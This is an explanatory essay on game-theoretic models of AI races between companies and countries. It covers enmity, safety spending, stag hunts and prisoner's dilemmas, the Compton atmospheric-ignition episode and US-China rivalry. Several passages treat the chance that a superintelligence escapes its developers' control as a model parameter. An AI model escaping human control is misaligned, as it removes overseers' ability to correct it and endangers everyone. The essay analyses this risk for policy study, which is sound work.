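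### Why all the danger comes from rivalry

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. Cutting corners therefore makes a disaster more likely without changing who wins.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that each team's expected payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety. In an example with two teams, each would expect 0.5 if both were fully safe. Each expects 0.375 when neither knows its own or the other's capability, 0.25 when each knows only its own, and 0.24 when both know both capabilities. If the teams could make a binding agreement, they would choose zero risk out of self-interest.

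In the 2013 model, a team with no rivals would also choose zero risk, because the only drawback of precautions is losing ground in the race. The country in the earlier sections had no rival either, but it still left too much risk because it paid for its own safety work and bore only part of the harm. The model leaves out that source of excess risk, so it shows the effect of a race alone, but not how much of the total danger a truce would remove.

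Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that rivalry alone can lead firms to deploy AI too early. In their model, this can happen even when maximising the firms' joint profits would serve society well.

### When safety has a price

In practice, safety work takes money, staff and computing power, and it delays the benefits of AI even for a developer with no rivals. Several later models add such costs. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer moves more slowly and also pays a fee that an unsafe one avoids. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and spending on safety delays the technology's arrival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies what happens when the inputs that developers buy for both speed and safety become cheaper.

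Occasionally, developers may be able to make AI safer without reducing its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and also makes them easier to oversee. A race would encourage developers to adopt such measures. But according to the same paper, other safety measures will probably reduce performance, and the 2013 model describes those.

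When safety costs money, even teams that cooperate perfectly will accept some risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the labs' profits. In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 6% if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

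Gan traces the difference to two forces. Each lab wants to win the prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If the labs still competed but each counted the danger to the others, it would fall to 33%. Either change alone removes more than half of the difference because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much risk of catastrophe for the same increase in its chance of winning.

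These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25% instead, the competition for the prize explains less of the difference, though still a large part of it.

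### Adding the people outside the race

The 2013 model includes only the teams' own gains and losses. Suppose a disaster would also cause everyone else a loss worth 50 times the prize. In the example where neither team knows anything, the risk is still 25%, because neither team takes that loss into account, but the expected loss rises from 0.25 to 12.75 times the value of the prize.

If the teams did take outsiders into account, they would behave quite differently. Let K be the loss to outsiders that each team counts when it chooses its safety. A disaster now costs the winner 1 + K instead of 1, while the gain from beating a rival is the same as before. The equilibrium becomes

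s = μ(1 + K)/(en)

In the example, both teams would choose full safety if K were only a third of the prize's value. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly notes that restraint would be easier to sustain in its model if firms took any of society's losses into account.

When safety costs money, the level of risk that is best for the racing teams is also higher than the level that is best for the world, because bystanders bear some of the harm. In the earlier example of safety spending, the risk starts at 10%. Suppose that two racing teams together bear 4% of the world's harm. If the race makes them skip safety work altogether, the risk stays at 10%. If they merged, they would reduce it to 2.5%, as the single country did, while the planner would reduce it to 0.1%.

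The excess risk is 7.5 percentage points (10% minus 2.5%) if we consider only the two teams, and 9.9 points if we also consider bystanders. Ending the race would remove only about three-quarters of the 9.9 points.

Gan's common rule has the same limitation, because it counts only the labs' own gains and losses. The best level of risk would be lower than 6% if the rule also counted the losses of people outside the labs. Counting customers' gains from having better AI sooner, which Gan also leaves out, would raise it again.

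### A single choice and a certain winner

In the 2013 model, all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. A team can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too, or threaten to speed up if the rival speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues describe a real race as a gradual process in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only where that process ends.

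Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. The firms always race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop for good, and seeing a rival's choices quickly can help them stop earlier, since each knows the other will notice if it stops. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while seeing the rival stop gives it less reason to continue.

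The 2013 model also makes the simplifying assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team slightly ahead is only slightly more likely to win. Cutting corners then brings a less certain reward, and the teams are usually safer. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing a dangerous system before it is ready, each team's own precautions protect it less, so both teams take fewer and the race is more dangerous than the 2013 model suggests.

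*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, instead of letting countries choose any level of safety. This two-way choice may be closer to the decision a government faces when someone proposes a moratorium. It also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because a country can no longer gain an advantage by being slightly less safe than its rival.

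Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) said that the lessons of their model depended on its results holding in more realistic models. Later work supports the basic result that a race can make teams take risks they would all prefer to avoid. How much risk the teams take depends heavily on what they can see, how much luck is involved and whether they can respond to each other.

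## Enmity and the disvalue of a rival's victory

The race examples so far set enmity, e, at 1, which means each team considers a rival's successful AI as bad as a disaster. Few rivals hate each other that much. At an enmity of 0.5, a team values a rival's success halfway between a disaster and its own success.

A team's enmity, e, equals the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. Suppose a team is certain to lose unless it takes a gamble that will either win the race or cause a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the gamble is worth 1 − p to the team. Losing is worth 1 − e, so the team gambles whenever p is less than e. A team with an enmity of 0.5 would therefore accept any chance of catastrophe below 50%.

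### Halving enmity

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the risk of disaster with two teams and a μ of 1.5.

| Enmity | Risk if neither team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 43% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

When neither team knows anything, halving enmity eliminates the risk. Beating the rival is now worth half as much, while a cut in safety raises the chance of disaster by as much as before. The formula μ/(en) gives 1.5, and since safety cannot go above 1, both teams take full precautions.

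When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so halving e doubles the leader's safety for any given lead. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader takes full precautions once its lead reaches 0.5 instead of 1, which happens in four races out of nine instead of one in nine.

When each team knows only its own capability, halving enmity raises safety by only a third, from half of a team's capability to two-thirds. As teams become more careful, their scores get closer, which makes cutting safety more tempting again and undoes part of the benefit. This is why private knowledge is slightly safer than public knowledge at an enmity of 1 but riskier at 0.5. Which is safer also depends on how much skill matters. If μ is 3 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 8% with private knowledge and 16% with public knowledge, because a weak team rarely wins when skill matters this much.

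Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, raising enmity from 1 to 1.5 in their formula doubles the risk from 25% to 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk would stay at 52%, because a follower with an enmity of 1 has already dropped every precaution it can. A real government that felt this way might turn to sabotage or war, which the model doesn't include.

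Lower enmity makes a race safer once it has started, but it does not change the level of risk at which a country would rather nobody built the AI.

### Arthur Compton and the Nazi bomb

In the summer of 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb had to compare a rival's victory with the end of the world. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

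Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton recalling that he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Compton also told Oppenheimer that the bombs "must never be made" without a firm conclusion that they were safe, according to CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*.

Taken literally, the remark implies that Compton's enmity was zero. Polborn (2025) reads it the same way in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, as the view of someone who thinks winning justifies no increase in the chance of extinction. Compton could have held this view and still found Nazi rule horrifying, because enmity measures how bad defeat is compared with a catastrophe.

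A less absolute version appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the public's interest in the story to her article. Compton had reportedly decided to stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. That limit would imply an enmity of 0.000003 if giving up the bomb had meant certain defeat, or 0.00003 if it had meant only a 10% chance of defeat.

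The remark about slavery is fairly good evidence of Compton's attitude because he published it himself, in his 1956 memoir, though he was writing 14 years later. The limit of three in a million rests on Buck's account. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, said that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or the better ones that followed. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter and probably a slip. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that Compton probably did set the limit, since he never disputed Buck's account. But he died in 1962, so he had little time to correct it.

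Even if Compton did set such a limit, nobody could have shown that the risk was below it. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in 1976 he wrote that it "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But Wiescher and Langanke explain that physicists could not rule ignition out when they tested the first bomb, because they had not yet measured the relevant nuclear reactions. Polborn calls the precision of the figure "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had made that kind of mistake, assuming that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord doubts that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculations was below 1%.

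Events also never tested whether Compton would have accepted defeat. Fear of a German bomb led him and Oppenheimer to press ahead while they tried to quantify the danger, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Continuing the work was consistent with Compton's remark, since only an explosion could have ignited the air. Germany had already surrendered by the first test, in July 1945.

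The evidence from the German side is even weaker. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a glowing star. Polborn thinks this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. But in the longer passage Ord quotes, Hitler already saw little benefit in the project and joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

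The physicist Max Tegmark calls the chance of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant" and wants AI companies to calculate it. He hopes that a figure several companies agree on would create the political will for global safety rules, according to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025). The figure would not show how much of that risk a company would accept to beat a rival.

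### What rivals fear

American leaders have often described AI as a contest with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that can match people at most tasks. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites these statements as signs that many Americans believe a race has begun. The statements show a strong wish to win, but not how much risk of catastrophe the speakers would accept.

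One fear behind them is permanent domination. If AI systems can improve their successors, a small lead could grow too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Another is dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, consider this fear reasonable because superintelligence would give a government enormous power to coerce and manipulate people.

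A third reason to fear a rival's victory is military defeat. A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, which would leave that enemy unable to deter an attack even if it had nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this, and other analysts expect spies to erode any lead. But a government may act on this fear even if the fear is mistaken.

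Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that these fears could push officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" reflected similar reasoning, since it implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Tolerating a double-digit chance of losing control would imply an enmity of at least 0.1, more than 30,000 times the figure implied by Compton's limit. However, the warning is a prediction about officials, and no government has said it would accept such a risk.

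China's view of an American victory is harder to judge. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies that favour competition. A hawk can reply that a government in a race has good reason to hide it, and that China could start racing later. Rendall and colleagues agree that China could start later, but fear that American talk of a race could cause it to.

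Companies usually have less at stake than countries. A company that loses the race loses profits, but its staff can still take the medicines that the winner's AI discovers. Enmity is higher when founders trust only their own company with the technology, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did. Part of this distrust is a fear that rivals will cause a disaster through carelessness. Good evidence about a rival's safety testing could relieve that fear, but not enmity, which concerns what would happen if the rival's AI worked.

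Many AI researchers seem willing to cooperate with their competitors. In July 2026 Tegmark told Democracy Now! that researchers from competing AI companies had written a joint letter asking for a way to slow down if necessary.

### How a planner would count a rival's victory

Suppose two countries are competing for a prize, such as control of a market, and each has an enmity of 0.5. If either succeeds, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5, so the total is 1.5 whoever wins. A planner who counts both countries equally would therefore accept no extra risk of catastrophe to change the winner. The same is true of national pride, since a result that humiliates one country is a triumph for the other.

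A victory that leads to lasting tyranny is different, because it could harm people everywhere, including most of the winner's own citizens. Let t measure how bad this would be for the world, where 0 means no worse than a victory that leaves people free and 1 means as bad as a catastrophe. The planner should accept an increase in the chance of catastrophe only if it is smaller than

t × (the reduction in the chance of lasting tyranny)

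Suppose a hawk believes a Chinese victory would carry a 50% chance of lasting tyranny and an American victory a 10% chance. If racing raises the American chance of winning by 30 percentage points at China's expense, it lowers the chance of tyranny by 12 points (0.3 × 0.4). With t at 0.5, racing would be worth up to 6 extra points of catastrophe risk.

Critics dispute how much the risk of tyranny depends on which country wins. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. If the chance of tyranny were 25% after a Chinese victory and 20% after an American one, the same race would lower the overall chance by only 1.5 percentage points and justify less than one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk. A planner would also have to count Chinese citizens' fear of American domination. If both victories were equally likely to end in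 tyranny, racing would not benefit the world, even if each side sincerely feared the other.

The value of t is just as open to dispute. Someone who agrees with Compton would put it close to zero, because people may one day overthrow a tyranny but extinction is permanent. But a superintelligence might prevent the revolts and succession struggles that have ended past tyrannies. If people's lives under such a regime were bad enough, t could be above 1.

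Hawks also argue that racing can reduce the risk of catastrophe itself. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a large lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The race model with public capabilities supports the first part of this plan, since a large enough lead allows the leader to take full precautions. A smaller lead is enough if the rival does not much dread the leader's victory.

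Rendall and colleagues doubt the rest of the plan. It assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the regime with tolerable losses. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The American lead may also shrink if racing provokes China to race too.

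Tegmark objects that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it and "take the rest of the world with them". If he is right, neither the United States nor China can win, so comparing their victories is irrelevant. A hawk who accepted this could still worry that China would not believe it, and would then want some way to make China stop as well.

### What might lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, but they do not test whether any of these would work. Promising the loser a share of the gains would also lower enmity, since it would have less to lose if a rival won.

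In Polborn's model, these efforts would reduce the risk only if they reached the most hostile party. All teams have the same enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Polborn's, players can value victory differently, and the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. Being more careful than that player weakens the others without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players are only as careful as the one who values victory most.

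Lower enmity may also not help if a small technical advantage is enough to win. Converted to the scale used here, Polborn's condition for two players implies that lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the temptation to loosen restrictions by two-thirds. If a technical advantage became three times as decisive, the temptation would return to its original level.

Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share solutions to the problem of controlling AI, even without a treaty. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and sharing would signal that a country wants to avoid a race. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This shows that bitter rivals can cooperate on safety when an accident would hurt them both. The Cold War continued, however, so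 the example is not evidence that such cooperation makes rivals less hostile.

More ambitiously, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in the atomic bomb project to avoid an arms race. President Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked it. Ord argues that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets, but nobody can know whether it would have worked.

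The American and British bomb programmes effectively merged, and Ord thinks the United States would probably not have finished a bomb during the war without British help. But the two countries were already allies, so their merger is better evidence of what countries can do when they trust each other than of how to build that trust. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists who went to Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design secrets to the Soviet Union.

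## When self-interest alone favours stopping

Rivals who distrust each other may still both have a selfish reason to stop, because a catastrophe would kill their own people too. People who favour racing often argue that each side would gain by building the AI whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" on roughly these grounds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that he misjudges the incentives. Whether each side would gain by building the AI regardless of what the other did depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with winning.

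### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, devised the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The two countries in the opening section that each refused to buy a safety measure were in this position. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other would not.

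In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers half a stag to a rabbit, so neither leaves if he expects the other to stay. But a hunter who stays after his partner leaves gets nothing, so each will leave if he expects the other to. Hunting together and hunting separately are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether the hunters trust each other to stay.

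### The threshold

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If a country wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and its rival loses L. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, each country suffers its own loss, D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

A country that is sure its rival has stopped will build only if

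(1 − p)W > pD

which is the same as

p < W/(W + D)

Below this threshold, each country builds even if the other stops. Above it, neither wants to build alone, so both stopping is an equilibrium. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The table shows one country's expected payoff below and above it, with W and L both set to 1.

| Who builds | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
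| Only this country | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both countries | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the rival | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get −0.45, though both would get 0 if neither built. At 20%, the game is a stag hunt. A country does better by not building if its rival doesn't build, but if its rival does, building too cuts its loss from 2.6 to 1.8.

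The threshold equals the highest risk that a country with no rivals would accept (7% in the earlier example), because a country whose rival has reliably stopped is in the same position as a country with no rivals.

Hunter Ash, another opponent of a pause whom the essay quotes, thinks restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%". That would be right if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. With the 10% threshold, Musk's 20% estimate of the risk would already make the race a stag hunt.

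But D may not be nine times W. The estimates by Jones and Bostrom showed that people may reasonably accept much higher risks for longer lives than for faster growth. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing could therefore agree with Musk about the danger and still want to build it after everyone else had stopped.

### What the fear of losing changes

The harm from defeat, L, does not appear in the threshold because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. However much the US government fears a Chinese victory, that fear is no reason to build if China is not building. But the worse defeat would be, the more harm the United States risks by mistakenly trusting China.

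Let q be the chance that the rival stops. If it does, stopping too saves a country pD − (1 − p)W. If it doesn't, having stopped costs the country (1 − p)(W + L)/2. Stopping is the better choice when

q × [pD − (1 − p)W] > (1 − q) × (1 − p)(W + L)/2

The next table gives the smallest q that satisfies this, with D still nine times W.

| Risk of catastrophe | Trust needed if L equals W | Trust needed if L is five times W |
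|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

The game changes abruptly at a risk of 10%, but behaviour probably would not. At 12%, for example, a country that greatly fears defeat would stop only if it were almost certain that its rival would stop too.

In the model, stopping is also permanent. If the rival might start again in ten years, a country that builds now also removes the chance of losing later, so the fear of defeat becomes a reason to build.

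Another assumption is that the winner gains only what the loser gives up, so two racing countries gain nothing combined. If the loser's loss (L) were half the winner's gain (W), because some of the winner's benefits spread, then at any risk below 2.7% both countries would be better off racing than stopping. The prisoner's dilemma would then apply only between 2.7% and 10%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

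In the model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, somebody is certain to develop AGI, and two countries choose only how fast to go. Each takes either a baseline path or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Countries on the same path have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

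(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost

and otherwise a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. If both countries stay on the baseline path, each expects 7. If the shared cost is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7.8, so both accelerate and each expects 6. If the shared cost is 2.5, a country that accelerates alone expects only 6.3, so each will stay on the baseline path as long as it expects the other to.

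In this model, how bad it is to come second does affect whether countries hurry. If coming second were worth nothing, the extra chance of winning would be worth 3 instead of 1.8, and a shared loss of 2.5 would no longer deter them. A careful country can still lose to a careful rival, so it always has some reason to hurry. Fear of losing is therefore a bigger obstacle to an agreement to go slowly than to an agreement not to build.

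Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Both start on the baseline path, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose the shared cost is 1, which produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. A country that cheats has a 10% chance of getting 7.8 before its rival reacts and otherwise ends up in a race worth 6, so cheating is worth about 6.2. Staying on the baseline path is worth 7. The threat of a race keeps both countries on that path unless AGI has more than a 56% chance of arriving in a single round. A round represents the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond, so slower detection weakens the threat by making AGI more likely to arrive before the rival reacts.

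Earnings before AGI also affect whether restraint is in a country's interest. Restraint is easier if the baseline path earns more in the meantime, and harder if a country that accelerates alone earns more from the products it sells before AGI. Anthropic's warnings to investors suggest that AI companies currently benefit commercially from moving fast.

### A pause that leaves the prize

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make the AI safe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − e, and a catastrophe −D. When the countries are equally capable and D is above a certain threshold, each will pause if the other does. Above a second, higher threshold, each will pause even if the other races.

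| Enmity | Chance of winning by racing alone | Pauses if its rival does when D exceeds | Pauses even alone when D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The last row assumes more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Like luck in the earlier race models, this uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to help.

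These conditions are easier to meet than the simple threshold, W/(W + D). Under that threshold, a 15% risk favours stopping only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the first row. In this model, a country that pauses keeps its chance of the prize, because one of the two countries eventually builds a safe AI. This assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If safety research made little progress during the pause, the countries would give up more for a smaller reduction in risk.

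A country that is well behind may have reason to race while the leader pauses. If enmity is 1 and the leader would win 88% of the time when both race or both pause, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. When D is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader still pauses and the follower races, a case Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

They think governments may be moving towards the conditions for a pause, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year. These are evidence of growing concern, but they do not show how governments would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay for general readers, they concede that current investment suggests the major powers still expect more benefit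 than harm from racing, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that both sides wanted.

### If superintelligence is a decisive weapon

Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing more dangerous for the racer. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the racer's data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home, which would defeat the purpose of an American project meant to protect democracy.

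The danger of war is the most disputed of these. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", as long as the chance of such disasters is not negligible. But a non-negligible chance may not be enough. If D is nine times W, a country facing a 5% risk would still build after its rival had stopped. A more decisive weapon raises W as well as D, and if both double, the threshold for stopping stays the same. Their argument works best as a reason to think p is high, because a weapon this powerful could go wrong for its owner in several ways.

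They also argue that checks on a rival could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers by mistake.) A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But that low figure depends on a very large gain from mutual restraint, which a government less worried about catastrophe would not expect.

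### Disagreement, secrecy and a game that ends

Trust can sustain restraint only if both countries think the risk is above their thresholds. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, and both have a threshold of 10%. Beijing will build even if Washington stops. Washington expects this and builds too, although it would prefer that neither did. Better diplomacy would not solve this, because Beijing would see no reason to stop even if Washington trusted it completely. Evidence that raised Beijing's estimate would help more.

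Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which could leave the decision to the least cautious. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries and reported that people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the projects. Most of those projects could not have competed with today's leaders, but the survey shows how widely opinions differ. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way.

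Another objection is that a rival could build a superintelligence in secret. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas with AGI "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If the rival's superintelligence worked, its victim would have no chance to retaliate. But above the threshold, a country has reason to stop even without the threat of retaliation, because if it secretly builds at a 20% risk, it expects to be worse off even if nobody ever finds out. Secrecy does make trust harder. At a 20% risk, a country that fears defeat five times as much as it values victory needs to be 71% confident that its rival is stopping before it will stop too, so it would race if there were a one-in-three chance that the rival was cheating.

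*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay from early 2026, adds that cooperation usually survives because cheats expect to be punished later. The first superintelligence might end the competition for good, leaving no later chance to punish whoever cheated. This is a serious problem below the threshold, where only the threat of a later race keeps countries careful. It matters much less in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even if the countries choose only once.

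The essay also argues that nobody can know the probabilities, so a government should choose the option it would regret least in the worst case. For a country that pauses, the worst case is permanent subordination, while a country caught cheating suffers only sanctions or a military strike. A reader objected that a country that cheated could also lose control of its AI. If cheating could lead to extinction, the rule no longer clearly favours it. The author replied that outsiders could not tell whether a paused rival was using its computers for safety research or to cheat, which makes the problem mostly one of verification.

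### The people neither country counts

Self-interest favours stopping only at a higher risk than the world should accept. In the example where a planner would accept a risk of up to 1%, the United States would build at any risk up to 6.8% if it expected to keep 30% of the gain, even if China had already stopped.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival makes this worse. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so it builds. But if a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would have left humanity with only a 2% risk. Building raises that risk to 10% for the sake of American security. Katzke and Futerman set humanity's point of view aside because they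 want to show that states could cooperate without adopting it.

Suppose the United States and China trusted each other completely and chose whatever was best for both together. They have about 1.75 billion people, or 21% of the world's population, so their joint D would still leave out almost four-fifths of the harm. If together they kept 60% of the gain, they would accept a risk of up to 2.8%. At a risk of 2%, they would expect to gain 0.17 from going ahead, while the world as a whole, including them, would expect to lose 1.

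A joint project between the United States and China would also spend too little on safety. It would leave 4.7 times as much removable risk as the planner would, compared with about 24 times for the United States alone and 6 times for China alone. Most of the improvement over the United States alone comes from also counting China's 1.4 billion people.

The rest of the world would have no say in a decision to stop, either. If the two countries expected to keep only 10% of the gain, they would refuse any risk above about 0.5%, and people elsewhere might lose cures for which they would have accepted a higher risk.

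## Why rivals may deploy early although both expect to lose

In a stag hunt, a country that trusts its rival to stop has a selfish reason to stop too. David Tan's model of AI deployment (December 2025, revised May 2026) rules out that trust. Two rivals each fear that the other will deploy a powerful AI first, so one of them deploys it even though both expect to lose. A worse catastrophe would not deter them. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that greater danger makes rivals more careful. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what one side does when the other holds back.

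### Leading and following

Suppose the party that deploys first (the leader) pays an investment of I and gains V if the AI works. The other party (the follower) gains nothing. With probability p the AI causes a catastrophe, which costs each of them D. The leader expects

(1 − p)V − pD − I

and the follower expects −pD.

Waiting does not protect the follower, because a catastrophe would hit it just as hard. pD therefore cancels when a party compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is above I/(1 − p), the *preemption threshold*. But the leader expects a gain only if V is high enough to cover pD as well. A planner who counts both parties counts pD twice. The table shows the three thresholds when I is 1 and p is 20%.

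| Threshold for V | Formula | If D is 20 | If D is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I/(1 − p) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Leader's break-even | (I + pD)/(1 − p) | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| Planner's | (I + 2pD)/(1 − p) | 11.25 | 21.25 |

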